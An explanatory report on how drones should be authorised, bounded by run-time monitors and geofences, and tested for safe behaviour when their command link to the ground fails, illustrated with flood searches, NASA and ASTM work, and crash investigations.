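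Groups representing private pilots told GAO that the safest arrangement today is ADS-B plus another method of detecting aircraft. In a hypothetical area where 80% of aircraft broadcast their position and a camera detects 70% of the rest in time, the drone detects 94% of them (80% plus 70% of 20%). In a mountain valley where hills block half of the broadcasts, ADS-B detects only 40%, and the total falls to 82% (40% plus 70% of 60%). Because terrain can block broadcasts, an operator should test the system in the terrain where the drone will fly.

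A second sensor also helps if satellite navigation fails. ADS-B uses GPS, so jamming near the helicopter can corrupt the position it broadcasts. A camera or microphone on the drone can still detect the helicopter, but it adds weight, and a heavier drone does more damage if it hits an aircraft.

Portable transmitters could make more crewed aircraft visible, including gliders without an electrical system. In tests in 2024, signal loss depended on where the pilot mounted the device, which way it pointed and how the aircraft was built, and losses from these causes could compound one another. Some pilots also worry that the authorities could use the signals to track them or enforce noise rules. A drone operator therefore can't assume that these cheaper devices would make every aircraft visible.

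### The missing two-way communication

A drone that receives a helicopter's position usually can't reply. GAO reported in February 2026 that drones and other aircraft lack a suitable means of two-way communication with each other. Aviation rules generally bar small drones from transmitting on ADS-B, because large numbers of them could saturate the frequency and make crewed aircraft harder to track.

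Drones transmit an identification signal called Remote ID over wifi or Bluetooth. It lets the police and others identify a drone and find its operator, but the FAA didn't design it for avoiding collisions. One researcher told GAO that some Remote ID transmitters reach far enough for a pilot to avoid the drone, while others that meet the same standard reach only a fraction as far.

A large military drone that loses its link can set its transponder to a code reserved for lost links, which alerts air traffic controllers. Small drones flying under Part 107 normally can't carry a transponder, so a nearby helicopter pilot may learn about a lost link only if the drone's operator phones or radios someone who can pass on the warning. With a suitable two-way system, the drone could broadcast that it has lost its link and will descend to a particular field, and the helicopter could send back that it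 is about to land there.

The FAA envisions all airspace users sharing their positions electronically, with the first systems working by about 2035. GAO found that the FAA had set no clear roles or technical milestones for including drones, and that its published milestones for detect and avoid went no further than 2026. FAA officials said limited resources had gone to the Part 108 rule and to waivers instead. The Department of Transportation agreed with GAO's recommendation to set out costs, roles and milestones, but drone operators don't yet have such a system to use.

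Some proposed replacements depend on networks that fail in disasters. The department has a programme to test whether cellular networks can make aircraft visible to one another. That could work well in Dallas under normal conditions, but after Hurricane Helene most cell sites in the affected North Carolina counties were down. A system for disaster flights also needs a direct signal between aircraft.

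Drone traffic management also depends on a working network. Under Part 108, certified companies called automated data service providers would supply drone operators with real-time data, according to *FAA Proposed Rule BVLOS*, a summary by the law firm Pillsbury. In trials in North Texas, delivery companies use traffic services to keep their planned flights apart. If the network fails, a drone can still follow its assigned route, but it won't receive updates when another drone changes course. Operators should therefore leave enough space between routes for all drones to carry out their lost-link plans at the same time.

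### The Kerr County collision and emergency flight restrictions

In July 2025, floods on the Guadalupe River killed more than 100 people in Kerr County, Texas. A drone hit one of the helicopters searching for the missing and forced it to land. Officials first blamed a private drone flying illegally in restricted airspace. The city later said testimony pointed to an authorised search drone that had flown too high and stalled.

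The remedy depends on which account is right. If the drone was on an illegal private flight, that would be a reason to find and penalise the pilot. If it belonged to the search, a ban on outside drones wouldn't have prevented the collision, and the people running the response needed to keep their own aircraft better separated.

Neither version shows that the drone had lost its link. A drone can fly too high because its pilot misjudged the height, someone entered the wrong setting or a sensor failed. It could also climb too high after losing its link if its return height was set too high. A stall doesn't show whether the link was lost either. To find out, investigators would need the drone's flight log, the control station's record of the link, and the heights that the coordinators had assigned to each aircraft. Without that information, it would be wrong to count the collision as a lost-link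 accident or as evidence that more autonomy would have prevented it.

To keep the airspace manageable in an emergency, the FAA in the United States can close an area around a disaster to aircraft that aren't taking part in the response. Participating aircraft operate under the direction of the official in charge at the scene. A drone team can use the FAA's process for flights of special governmental interest to request urgent authorisation to enter.

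Aircraft with permission to enter the airspace must still be kept apart, so the coordinator also needs each drone's area, maximum height and lost-link plan, and a phone number or radio channel that somebody will answer. If a drone's lost-link plan is to climb to 100 metres and fly home, the coordinator has to keep helicopters out of that path or make the team choose another plan.

Drones flown by people outside the emergency response still endanger crewed aircraft. In January 2025 a drone hit a firefighting aeroplane near Los Angeles and put a hole in its wing. According to federal prosecutors, the man flying the drone had lost sight of it. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* reports that the FAA's head cited a strike on a firefighting aircraft that month when arguing for Part 108. The case only weakly supports that rule, because a person who ignores a flight restriction may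 ignore the new rule too. It better supports software that keeps consumer drones out of closed airspace, provided the drone receives the restriction before it takes off.

### Whether autonomy adds danger near low-flying helicopters

Helicopter crews have good reason to distrust drones that fly without a pilot in control. Rescue crews work close to the ground, where trees and buildings hide small aircraft, and they change course when they spot someone. A helicopter lowering a rescuer on a winch can't quickly move aside. If a drone loses contact and switches to autonomous flight nearby, the crew may not know it is there or where it will go.

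Supporters of autonomy reply that a disconnected drone is less dangerous if its behaviour is predictable and everyone knows the plan. They have a point, because a known route greatly reduces the area that a coordinator has to protect. A drone flying at 15 metres per second can cover 9 km in ten minutes. If it can choose any direction, it could be anywhere in an area of about 254 square kilometres. If it must follow a declared 3 km route home, with a margin of 50 metres on either side, the protected area is about 0.3 square kilometres, almost 850 times smaller.

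Both sides are partly right, because they mean different kinds of autonomy. A drone is easier to avoid if its software holds a declared route and lands at a declared point, but harder to avoid if the software searches wherever it calculates that people are likely to be, even if it searches well. A geofence can reduce the difference. If it keeps the searching drone within 1 km of a chosen point, the coordinator has to protect about 3.1 square kilometres, which may be practical for a short search.

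A declared plan helps only if it reaches the helicopter crew. Nagarajan and colleagues warned that a manoeuvre the operator expects can still surprise other pilots. The drone must also follow the plan, which the Fire Scout near Washington failed to do. Detect-and-avoid systems can reduce the remaining danger, but a drone that swerves around one helicopter leaves the route that a second crew was told to expect.

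Operators can limit that problem by deciding in advance how the drone may avoid other aircraft. Near low-flying helicopters, it could be allowed to stop and descend within its corridor, or land if the ground is clear, but never to climb or leave the corridor sideways. Where people or floodwater below make descending unsafe, the coordinator should keep helicopters and drones in separate areas or have them fly at different times. If the link drops, the drone's operator should immediately tell the coordinator, who can hold the helicopters back until someone has seen the drone on the ground.

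## Designing oversight for a drone nobody can reach

While the link is down, the operator can warn a helicopter crew but can't stop the drone or approve anything it does. Requiring a person to approve each action is therefore no safeguard during an outage. A drone that waits for approval may hover until its battery runs out, and one that acts without approval is unsupervised.

When communications fail, letting a drone act unless somebody objects can be worse than making it wait for approval. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) describes both arrangements for DroneResponse, a research system for emergency drones that can deliver flotation devices. In one, the drone waits for a person to send it out and asks for instructions on specific tasks. In the other, it can start a delivery by itself, and a person can cancel it. If the link fails, the cancellation never arrives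 and the delivery goes ahead. The software should not assume that the operator had a chance to object unless the ground station has confirmed receiving the drone's notice.

People can still supervise a drone they can't reach, but only through decisions made before take-off, limits built into the aircraft, and a review of its records after the flight.

### Before, during and after the flight

Before take-off, the crew decides where and how high the drone may fly, until when, and what it may do there. For a flood search, the permission might let the drone fly over the river between two bridges, at heights of 30 to 60 metres, until 3 p.m., and take pictures but not drop anything. Writing this down lets a second person notice if the area overlaps a helicopter landing site. Each permission needs an expiry time because it can't account for later changes, such as a boat that sets off twenty minutes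 after the drone.

During the flight, only onboard software can enforce the permission. It can stop the drone from crossing a boundary or using the battery it needs to get home, because the drone can measure its position and remaining charge. It can't recognise a poor decision within those limits, such as circling an empty car for ten minutes while someone calls for help two streets away. It also fails if the measurements are wrong, since a drone whose position estimate is off by 50 metres can cross a boundary without detecting the crossing.

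After the flight, the crew can compare what the drone did with what its permission covered, which can reveal violations that harmed nobody. Suppose drones exceed their permission on one flight in 50 and crash on one in 1,000. Over 1,000 flights, reviewers who examine only crashes will look at one flight and miss at least 19 of the 20 violations.

The drone's log should record the permission in force, the time of the last valid message from the ground, the sensor readings, and the rule that led to each action. Without the permission on record, a reviewer can't tell whether the software failed to follow the crew's instructions or the instructions were bad. The drone should also send a short summary whenever the link returns, because the log may be lost if the drone sinks.

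### How run-time assurance works

Keeping software within limits is much easier than proving that all its decisions will be good. A neural network that steers by camera may meet a scene unlike anything in its training, and nobody can test every scene. *Run-time assurance* adds a simple, verified monitor that switches from the complex controller to a safe fallback when the aircraft is about to break a set limit. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose as restricting a learned controller's authority without trying to fully verify it.

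*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021), from the international standards body ASTM, describes the parts of an oversight system for uncrewed aircraft. The *complex function* handles difficult tasks, such as choosing a search route. The *safety monitor* tracks that function, the aircraft's behaviour, or both. The *recovery function* is the trusted fallback, which might hover or land the drone. A switch lets only the complex function or the recovery function command the aircraft at a time, and an input manager checks sensor data before the trusted parts use it.

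The switching rule has to allow for the distance the drone travels before it stops. Suppose a drone flies towards its boundary at 15 metres per second and the monitor takes up to one second to react. The drone covers up to 15 metres in that time. If it then brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it needs another 15² ÷ (2 × 3) = 37.5 metres. With 10 metres allowed for position error, the fallback must take over at least 62.5 metres before the boundary. At 5 metres per second, the same calculation gives about 19 metres.

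In an area 300 metres wide, the faster drone would therefore have only the middle 175 metres for normal flight, while the slower one would have about 262. The monitor also shouldn't hand control back at the line where it took over, because the drone might then keep switching between the two controllers.

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain a further rule, called *coverage*, in *ASTM F3269*, their paper on the standard's revision. Wherever the complex function operates, the aircraft needs a monitor that can detect the function's misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer must add it or bar the drone from operating there. For example, a drone whose only fallback is to land shouldn't fly over a crowd. The monitor and fallback must also be as reliable as the complex function would otherwise have needed to be.

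This rule matters when the link drops because ASTM allows a person to act as the recovery function, and a pilot can take over only while the link works. Without another fallback on board, the drone should stop using the complex function as soon as the link is lost. An operator can check for another fallback before take-off by crossing out every safeguard that relies on the pilot and seeing what remains.

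The fallback also provides evidence for the later review. According to the 2017 edition of the ASTM standard, repeated fallbacks in one mission could mean the complex function wasn't working properly. A programme that counts each fallback as a success may therefore overlook a fault in its main software.

On-board limits can restrain human pilots too. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports test flights in which software kept a crewed F-16 fighter within limits on height, area and g-force, even when the pilot deliberately gave unsafe commands. The software gradually took control from the pilot as the aircraft approached a limit. The aircraft still slightly exceeded the limits at times, so a drone operator should set software limits a margin inside the boundary that other people rely on.

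The same approach can restrain a drone that takes commands from a language model. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes a flight test inside a cage in which a server rejected a target 30 metres outside the geofence. The drone held its position and later landed normally. The hardware demonstrations were single runs of short missions, so they don't show how often the check would fail. If the software that picks targets runs on the drone, the check has to run there too.

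### NASA's flight tests

*Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that NASA tested on an eight-rotor drone. The system ran separately from the commercial autopilot, monitored several dangers at once, and commanded the most urgent response.

| Danger | Trigger in the tests | Response |
|---|---|---|
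| Failing satellite navigation | Signal quality at a preset failure level | Land immediately |
| Low battery | Less than 200 seconds of flight left | Land immediately |
| Lost pilot radio link | Control signal below a set minimum | Fly to an assigned landing point |
| Nearby obstacle | Within about 15 metres | Hover |
| Crash onto people | Estimated likelihood and severity | Land immediately, fly to the landing point, or carry on |

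If several dangers arose together, an immediate landing took priority over flying to the landing point, which took priority over hovering. The researchers first made 61 flights with the system disconnected from the autopilot, so they could check its recommendations without risk. They then made 54 flights in which the system could control the drone.

On one of these, the system ordered two hovers near buildings, a flight to the landing point, and an immediate landing. It detected an obstacle and a danger to people at the same time twice, and correctly chose the more urgent response both times. It produced results at least once a second, and the autopilot responded as expected in almost all cases.

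These are good results for the switching logic, but they don't show that the drone could finish a flight safely without a pilot. The buildings and crowds were virtual, and the pilot took over after each response to move the drone on to the next test. The system also relied on the autopilot's landing and hovering modes, so it had no independent way to fly if the autopilot failed. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that a full version would need one.

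One flight included a real communication problem. The telemetry link to the ground station weakened, and the autopilot's own lost-link response started before the research system acted. The pilot could intervene only because he still had a separate radio link. He made the drone hover, waited about a minute for the signal to recover, and resumed the flight.

The response to a low battery would need to change for a flood, because landing immediately could put the drone in the water. With 200 seconds left, a drone flying at 12 metres per second can still cover 2.4 km in still air, which may be enough to reach dry ground. The response to a possible crash also needs care, since the system once ordered an immediate landing while the drone was over a dense virtual crowd. Landing quickly leaves less time in which the drone might fail, but it may also bring the propellers down among people.

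The NASA design includes a useful restriction for a drone out of contact. The drone can hover or land by itself, but after a safety response it can resume its planned route only if the pilot gives permission over the radio, which leaves the pilot to decide whether the danger has passed.

### Geofences and independent flight termination

In *Defining a Good Geofence for UAS*, Hayhurst, Dill and colleagues divide a geofence's job into loading the limits, navigating within them, identifying an impending violation, and acting to avoid it. A mistake at any step can let the drone leave its permitted area. Their example of a failure is an Army drone that flew from Fort Huachuca to Colorado.

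NASA built a separate device called Safeguard to enforce boundaries. According to NASA, it can prompt a drone to find another route or make an emergency landing, and it can cut the drone's power as a last resort. In one test, researchers let a drone enter a no-fly zone, and Safeguard cut its power at nearly 100 feet (30 metres). A drone that loses power can keep moving sideways as it falls, and air resistance and tumbling make its path hard to predict, so researchers terminated two flights to measure how the aircraft fell (NASA, 2020).

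Safeguard also keeps calculating the path the drone would take to the ground if it lost all power. In the system Ancel and colleagues tested, Safeguard triggered an immediate landing if that path crossed a boundary. This is safer than waiting for the drone to reach the boundary, because a drone that loses power just inside the boundary may land outside it.

European guidance treats flight termination as a last resort. EASA's *Means of Compliance with Special Condition SC Light UAS Medium Risk 01* (2022) distinguishes contingency measures, which return the drone to its intended flight area, from emergency measures, which are used when contingency measures fail. A drone that has lost its link but is still following its plan therefore does not need to cut its motors. Termination is meant to bring an out-of-control drone down inside the ground buffer, before it reaches people further away.

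The termination system has to be independent of whatever has failed. EASA calls for it to use a different radio receiver and frequency band from those that control the drone, and a separate ground unit. If the system triggers automatically, it should get the drone's position from a different source. It may share the main power supply, because a drone that loses power will fall anyway. The crew should check the system before the first flight of the day at each site.

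EASA's calculation shows why the termination system needs to be separate from the drone's other systems. For a typical lower-risk operation, EASA assumes that a drone leaves its permitted volume less than once in 1,000 flight hours. If termination then fails less than once in 100 attempts, the drone flies beyond the buffer less than once in 100,000 hours. But if one in ten of the original failures also disables the termination system, the drone could fly beyond the buffer as often as about once in 9,000 hours.

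Cutting the motors over people may be worse than letting the drone fly on. A 2 kg drone that falls from 50 metres hits the ground at about 31 metres per second, ignoring air resistance. Suppose the drone has strayed over a market, where a fall would have a 20% chance of hitting someone. If it is flying steadily, will reach open fields within a minute, and has a 1% chance of falling before then, letting it fly on reduces the chance of hitting someone to 0.2%. Cutting the motors could be safer if the drone is heading into the path of landing aircraft.

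An automatic termination system should act while the drone is still over its buffer. Beyond the buffer, the system needs a map of where people are likely to be, and that map may be wrong.

Some operators argue that termination systems do more harm than good. Franken, Metz and Zuidhof (2025), in *Probability of a UAS Flyaway*, a white paper from the Dutch association of professional drone operators, report one flyaway in 1,411,183 flight hours. They define a flyaway as an out-of-control flight that ends outside its permitted volume. They say a termination system is far more likely to malfunction than to be needed, and that a malfunction can crash a healthy drone.

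The paper's flyaway rate comes from voluntary reports by operators with an interest in lighter rules. The paper gives the rate as 1.4 per million hours, but its own numbers work out to 0.7. Because that rate is based on only one flyaway, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 50 million hours to one in 250,000. The paper also credits trained pilots with preventing flyaways after a loss of control, which they can't do without a link.

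Still, the association is right to count the crashes that a safety device can cause. If flyaways happen once in 1.4 million hours, a termination system that fires by mistake more often than that will cause more crashes than there are flyaways to prevent. The crashes it causes may do less harm, because they happen over ground the operator has chosen. Franken and colleagues quote JARUS's assumption that a termination system fails one time in ten, but they give no measured rate. So a buyer has to ask the supplier how often the system fails when needed and how often it fires by mistake.

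### From flying home to choosing whom to help

All of these safeguards support flight autonomy. But needing a drone to fly home alone doesn't show that it should also decide whom to follow or when to drop a load.

When the drone flies home, the crew has already chosen the destination, anyone can see whether it arrived, and it can often land early if something goes wrong. But when it chooses between two people in the water, the crew may not have specified whom to prioritize. Nobody may ever find out whether it chose well, and no fallback can recover the time it spent on one person while the other drifted away.

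Run-time assurance helps less with choices such as whether a drone should interrupt a search to make a detour. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), earlier work has focused mainly on vehicle safety, such as avoiding a collision. The paper proposes also checking whether a command would still let a car reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A drone could use a similar check to reject a detour that would leave too little battery to finish its search, but the check wouldn't show whether the detour was worth more than the search.

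*Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (2025) gives the example of a drone that is searching for a lost hiker and finds a backpack at the start of a trail. An AI model judges whether the backpack is relevant and plans what to do next. A separate layer checks the plan against outside evidence, uncertainty and the risk to the drone's resources, and lets it proceed only if it is acceptable. This could stop the drone from abandoning a good search area because of a weak clue. But if the hiker has just phoned home, even a drone that reasons well will keep searching while it is disconnected, because it can't receive the news.

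People can settle some priorities in advance. The NASA project that led to the ASTM standard included rules for when to put safety before the mission and human life before the aircraft. Most crews would agree with both priorities, but neither helps a drone choose between two people.

### When waiting for permission costs a life

The best argument for mission autonomy is that a person whom only the drone can see may die while it waits for instructions. Nagarajan and colleagues add in their survey of contingency management that even a pilot with a link may be too busy or lack an accurate picture of the scene.

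Suppose a drone carrying a flotation aid finds somebody in a river, 3 minutes' flight from the nearest radio signal. If a rule always requires human approval, the drone has to fly back, wait a minute for the commander to decide, and return, which takes 7 minutes in total. In a current of 1.5 metres per second, the person will have drifted 630 metres by then and may have gone under.

Dropping the aid immediately has risks too. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* warns that a drop could hinder a boat crew that is about to reach the person. The detector may also have mistaken a log for a person, in which case a drone carrying only one aid would have none left for anyone it finds later.

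Whether to drop depends on how these risks compare. Suppose a correct drop saves a life one time in five, and a mistaken one costs a life one time in 50. If *p* is the chance that the drop is correct, dropping saves more lives than it costs when:

p ÷ 5 > (1 − p) ÷ 50

This is true when *p* is above about 9%, which means that on these assumed figures, the drone should drop the aid even when it is probably wrong. A mistaken drop of a heavy crate of supplies might kill someone one time in five, so *p* would have to exceed 50%. Nagarajan and colleagues list people in the drop zone as a reason for a relief drone to change its plans.

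The opposing case therefore holds for a light flotation aid, at least where no boat is near, but it doesn't justify letting the drone choose its own mission. The commander can authorise one action in one place before the link drops, and let the drone judge only whether the conditions for it are met. The drone may misjudge them, because detectors make mistakes, especially in bad light.

### A flood-search authorisation

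A crew can decide what to authorise by asking whether the drone can reverse an action and how much harm a delay would do. The drone can easily break off a survey, and finishing it can usually wait. Descending to look is also easy to reverse, but someone may die if the drone delays, so it should be free to descend. Leaving the area can usually wait, and it risks a collision with a helicopter, which can't be reversed. Dropping aid is the hardest case because it is both irreversible and urgent.

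The table applies this to a drone searching a flooded river. The times are examples, and a crew would have to adapt them to its own aircraft and river. Every permission also ends when the drone reaches its point of no return.

| Action | With a link | Without a link | Expiry | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the survey | Yes, unless the pilot stops it | Yes, along the planned lines only | 5 minutes after the link drops | Turning back costs little, and helicopters may need the airspace |
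| Descend to look | Yes, unless the pilot stops it | Yes, to 30 metres, away from mapped wires | 1 minute per look | The drone can climb again, and a closer picture may prevent a false report |
| Drop a flotation aid | If the pilot approves, or during a drop window unless the pilot cancels | Only during a drop window that the commander has already opened | 10 minutes after the commander opens or renews the window | Waiting may cost a life, but nobody can take the aid back |
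| Follow a person | Yes, while the pilot checks the picture | Only to measure how they are drifting | 2 minutes | Rescuers don't know about the person until the drone reports |
| Leave the area | Only if the airspace coordinator agrees | No, except along the declared route home | The ban doesn't expire | Helicopter crews rely on the boundary |

A *drop window* is a period in which the commander lets the drone drop an aid without further approval. Before opening one, the commander checks where the boats are and picks a stretch of river that none of them can reach soon. If the nearest boat is 10 minutes away, the window should last at most 10 minutes, because after that a boat could be beside the person. The drone must also check that its camera shows no boat nearby. If the link is down and the commander can't renew the window, it expires.

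The limit on following may seem harsh, because people want the drone to stay with somebody in danger, and staying is useful while the drone has a link. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020) describes a river search in which a drone detects a victim, raises an alert and starts tracking. The person in charge of the drones confirms the picture, and the incident commander directs a boat to the victim. The drones in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) also start tracking when they detect a person with enough confidence.

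Without a link, the alert reaches nobody, and a drone could follow the victim until its battery ran out. Following the victim for two minutes is enough to measure the direction and speed of the drift. If the drone then takes 3 minutes to reach a radio signal, someone drifting at 1.5 metres per second will be about 270 metres further downstream when the report arrives. Rescuers can use the measured drift to decide where to look.

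If the person drifts across the boundary during those two minutes, the drone should stop following and go to report. The person may die as a result, but a helicopter crew may be working on the other side because the coordinator told them no drone would be there.

### Deliberate jamming and false commands

Under the rules in the table, a drone gains no new permissions when it loses its link, so nobody can unlock any by jamming it. It may drop an aid during an open window whether or not the link works. Jamming can still prevent the pilot from cancelling the drop, so the commander should open a window only for actions whose worst likely result is acceptable. This is a good reason to allow a light flotation aid and refuse a heavy crate.

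Reconnection is another weak point. Shrestha and colleagues warn that an attacker may use jamming to break a drone's pairing with its controller, then connect a different controller. The drone should therefore require any reconnecting station to prove its identity, and should reject copies of old commands. A second authorised person should have to approve any order to enlarge the search area or open a drop window. An order to stop searching is usually less dangerous, although a false order to land could still bring the drone down in the river.

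Nobody, including the legitimate pilot, should be able to change certain limits during the flight. The F-16 tests suggest that on-board software can keep an aircraft within an outer boundary even when it receives deliberately unsafe commands. Such a boundary would also limit what an intruder could do with a stolen connection, provided the intruder couldn't alter the stored boundary.

Termination systems also need protection, because a false signal could bring down the aircraft. iTeh Standards' *Aerospace series* summarises a draft European standard that requires these systems to be independent of the drone's other systems but excludes IT security. A system that meets the standard may still accept an unauthorised signal, so buyers should ask about security separately.

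### Privacy

A search drone films people when they are vulnerable, such as a family on a roof in their nightclothes. *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones* (2024) reports a field trial in which exploration was more efficient with autonomous drones than with the usual organisation without them. It also found that sending sound and video might overload firefighters with information and raise privacy concerns.

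Losing the link reduces the first problem, because nobody receives the video, but it can make the second worse. A disconnected drone may keep recording after its camera turns towards a bedroom window, because no pilot can see this and move the camera. The crew can limit this in advance by setting the drone to record only inside the search area and to keep sound off unless it is needed for the search. The two-minute limit on following people also protects their privacy.

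Shrestha and colleagues note that a drone's emergency procedures may include deleting sensitive flight data. This would protect people's privacy if a stranger found the drone, but on a search flight it could erase the only picture of a survivor. Encrypting the data is better because the crew can still read it if they recover the drone. They should keep all the images until the search and any investigation are over, then delete those they no longer need. The flight log contains much less about other people, so they can keep it longer.

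### Who answers for harm

Aviation rules put someone in charge of each flight. In the United States, that person is the pilot under Part 107 and would be an operations supervisor under the proposed Part 108. If a drone causes harm, the person in charge may have had no part in the decision that led to it. It is fairer to ask who made that decision and what they could have known at the time.

Suppose a disconnected drone drops a flotation aid in front of a rescue boat, and the boat swerves and injures someone. If the drone dropped it after the window closed, the fault probably lies with the manufacturer or whoever changed the software. If the window was open because the commander hadn't asked where the boats were, the commander should answer for it. If the commander asked and the boat crew gave the wrong position, the mistake was the crew's. An operator who sent the drone out with a camera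 fault that hid the boat would share the blame. Courts may divide responsibility differently, but they would need the same facts.

Everyone involved knows before take-off that the link might fail, so being unable to reach the drone is a poor defence for any of them. Each permission should therefore include the name of the person who gave it and the time. If the records can't show who authorised a drop, the organisation that launched the drone should be held responsible, since it chose to fly without keeping adequate records.

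## Testing whether the drone is safe without its link

Before the first real outage, an organisation responsible for a drone needs to know how the drone will behave without its link. It can find out directly by cutting the link on purpose many times and comparing what the drone does with what the crew intended.

Ordinary flying is a slow way to learn whether a drone is safe without its link, because the drone uses its lost-link plan only when something goes wrong. The CAA's *GM1 Article 11 Annex E* distinguishes functional tests, which repeat the planned operation up to its limits, from induced failure tests, which deliberately trigger systems that normally stay idle. The FAA's criteria for the Flirtey F4.5 delivery drone, printed in the Federal Register's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022), also require the maker to show by test that a probable failure won't make the drone lose control or leave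 its permitted area.

### Simulation, bench tests and flights

Testing should start in simulation, where a crash damages nothing. A computer can simulate thousands of lost links overnight, each with a different wind, battery level and position, and find the conditions in which the plan fails. But a simulator includes only the problems its makers thought of, and the Czech cave-search team's, for example, left out propeller vibration. EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* (2022) lets a manufacturer replace some flight hours with ground or laboratory tests, but only if these give at least as much confidence in the design.

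Bench tests come next, with the propellers off and the radios joined by a cable so that a technician can weaken the signal gradually without disturbing other radios. Switching off the controller tests only the simplest kind of lost link, in which the signal stops all at once. The technician should also block the uplink and the downlink separately, and freeze the control station while its heartbeat signal continues. This last fault left the Tekever circling near Lydd.

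For the flight tests, the crew needs empty ground, a termination system and a safety pilot with a separate radio. The drone must not treat that radio as a working command link, or it won't start its lost-link plan. A flight can't count as a pass if the safety pilot takes over, as NASA's pilot did after each automatic response, because the drone didn't complete the flight on its own.

Once the drone can handle a lost link as the only fault, the crew should add a second fault. A test of Amazon's MK30, a delivery drone with six propellers, shows why. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes a flight at Pendleton, Oregon, on 21 February 2025. Amazon was testing the drone's "safe contingent landing", in which it looks for a clear place to land. Staff put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the MK30 while it hovered.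 The MK30 detected the other drone and descended, but hit the cart. It came to rest on the ground, took off again unexpectedly, began to oscillate and crashed.

Nobody was hurt, and a test range is the right place for such a crash. The drone escaped one hazard by descending into another, and Amazon might never have found this failure by testing the two hazards separately.

A crew can build its combined tests from a short list of conditions.

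| Condition | Settings to test | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Open field, beside buildings, behind a ridge, near wires | Return height too low, or nowhere clear to land |
| Wind on the way home | Calm, moderate, strongest permitted | Battery reserve based on still air |
| Battery when the link drops | Full, half, just above the point of no return | Drone waits too long before leaving |
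| Satellite navigation | Good, lost, false | Drone tries to fly home on a bad position |
| Reconnection | Never, during the return, during the landing | Drone or pilot resumes the mission too soon |

These settings give 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 324 combinations. A crew that can't fly them all can cover every pair of settings, such as a low battery with a strong headwind, in a few dozen flights and run the remaining combinations in simulation. The crew should feed false positions to the autopilot through software, because a false satellite signal sent by radio could mislead other aircraft.

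### What counts as a pass

The crew should set the pass criteria before the flight, because the drone's condition afterwards doesn't show whether it flew safely. A drone that strays through a helicopter corridor has failed even if it lands undamaged. If the plan names a pond for ditching, a drone that ditches there has passed. For a return home, the crew might require the drone to leave within one second of its timer running out, stay within 50 metres of the declared route, land within 5 metres of the chosen point and have two minutes of battery left.

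The crew has to check that the drone does what they intended, as well as that it follows the settings they stored in its software. The Vapor 55 that set off for the Coral Sea was following its settings, so it would have passed a test that checked only whether it obeyed them.

For each flight, the crew should record:

- the software version, settings, wind and battery level;
- when it cut the link, and when the drone recognised the loss;
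- each action the drone took, what triggered it, and the route it flew;
- when the link returned, and when anyone took control.

The ground and aircraft clocks must agree, or nobody can tell whether a timer ran for 10 seconds or 14. The crew should also log abandoned tests, because leaving them out makes the drone look safer than it is.

Expert test pilots may not run into problems that ordinary crews will meet. EASA says the test programme should assume that operators may use pilots with limited experience, though better-qualified pilots may be needed to test the aircraft's limits. In a lost-link test, the pilot's experience matters most before take-off and after reconnection, when the pilot can still make a mistake.

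### How much a run of clean flights proves

If a drone fails to follow its plan after 1% of lost links, the chance that it gets through 300 independent tests without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A crew that sees 300 clean tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, after *n* clean tests:

upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works because the chance of *n* tests without a failure is roughly e^(−n × failure rate), which falls to 5% when *n* × failure rate is about 3.

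At 20 link cuts a day, 300 tests take three working weeks. Supporting a bound of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean tests, or about six years at the same pace. If one test fails, the bound becomes about 4.7 ÷ n, so the crew needs roughly 475 tests in total to support the same 1%. The crew should choose the number of tests in advance, because stopping once the results look good would make them misleading.

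The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the flights the drone will make. If 270 of the 300 clean tests were over an open field and 30 were among buildings, the bound for flights among buildings is 10%. A drone that failed there one time in 20 would have about a one-in-five chance of passing all 30.

Repeating an easy test provides little evidence that the drone is safe, and even less when the same mistake could affect every repeat. Ten link cuts on one flight all happen in the same weather and with the same home point. A crew that enters the home point once and then cuts the link 300 times has tested its entry procedure only once.

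A grid of 324 combinations of test conditions overrepresents rare ones, because it gives a gale with false satellite positions as much weight as a calm afternoon. This is useful for finding faults, but to estimate how often the drone will fail in service, the crew should draw test conditions at random, in proportion to how often they expect the drone to meet them.

Regulators usually count flight hours instead of lost links. The CAA asks for 30 failure-free hours at SORA level I, 300 at level II, 3,000 at level III and 30,000 at level IV. These figures follow the same rule, so 3,000 failure-free hours at level III support a rate below one loss of control per 1,000 hours.

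Those hours may provide little evidence about how the drone handles lost links. At 0.02 lost links per flight hour, the rate in the earlier fleet example, 3,000 hours would include about 60. Even if the drone handled all 60 correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 5%. Deliberately cutting the link 300 times without a failure could lower that bound to 1%, which at the same rate of link loss means less than one failed response per 5,000 flight hours. Ordinary flying would take 15,000 hours to give the same result.

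### Software updates and wider operation

Two MK30s crashed at Pendleton within four minutes of each other on 16 December 2024. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg investigation, reports that one cut power to its propellers at 217 feet (66 metres) and the other at 183 feet. Faulty lidar readings had made them respond as if they had landed. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, an unofficial copy of the NTSB's record, gives the probable cause as a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update.

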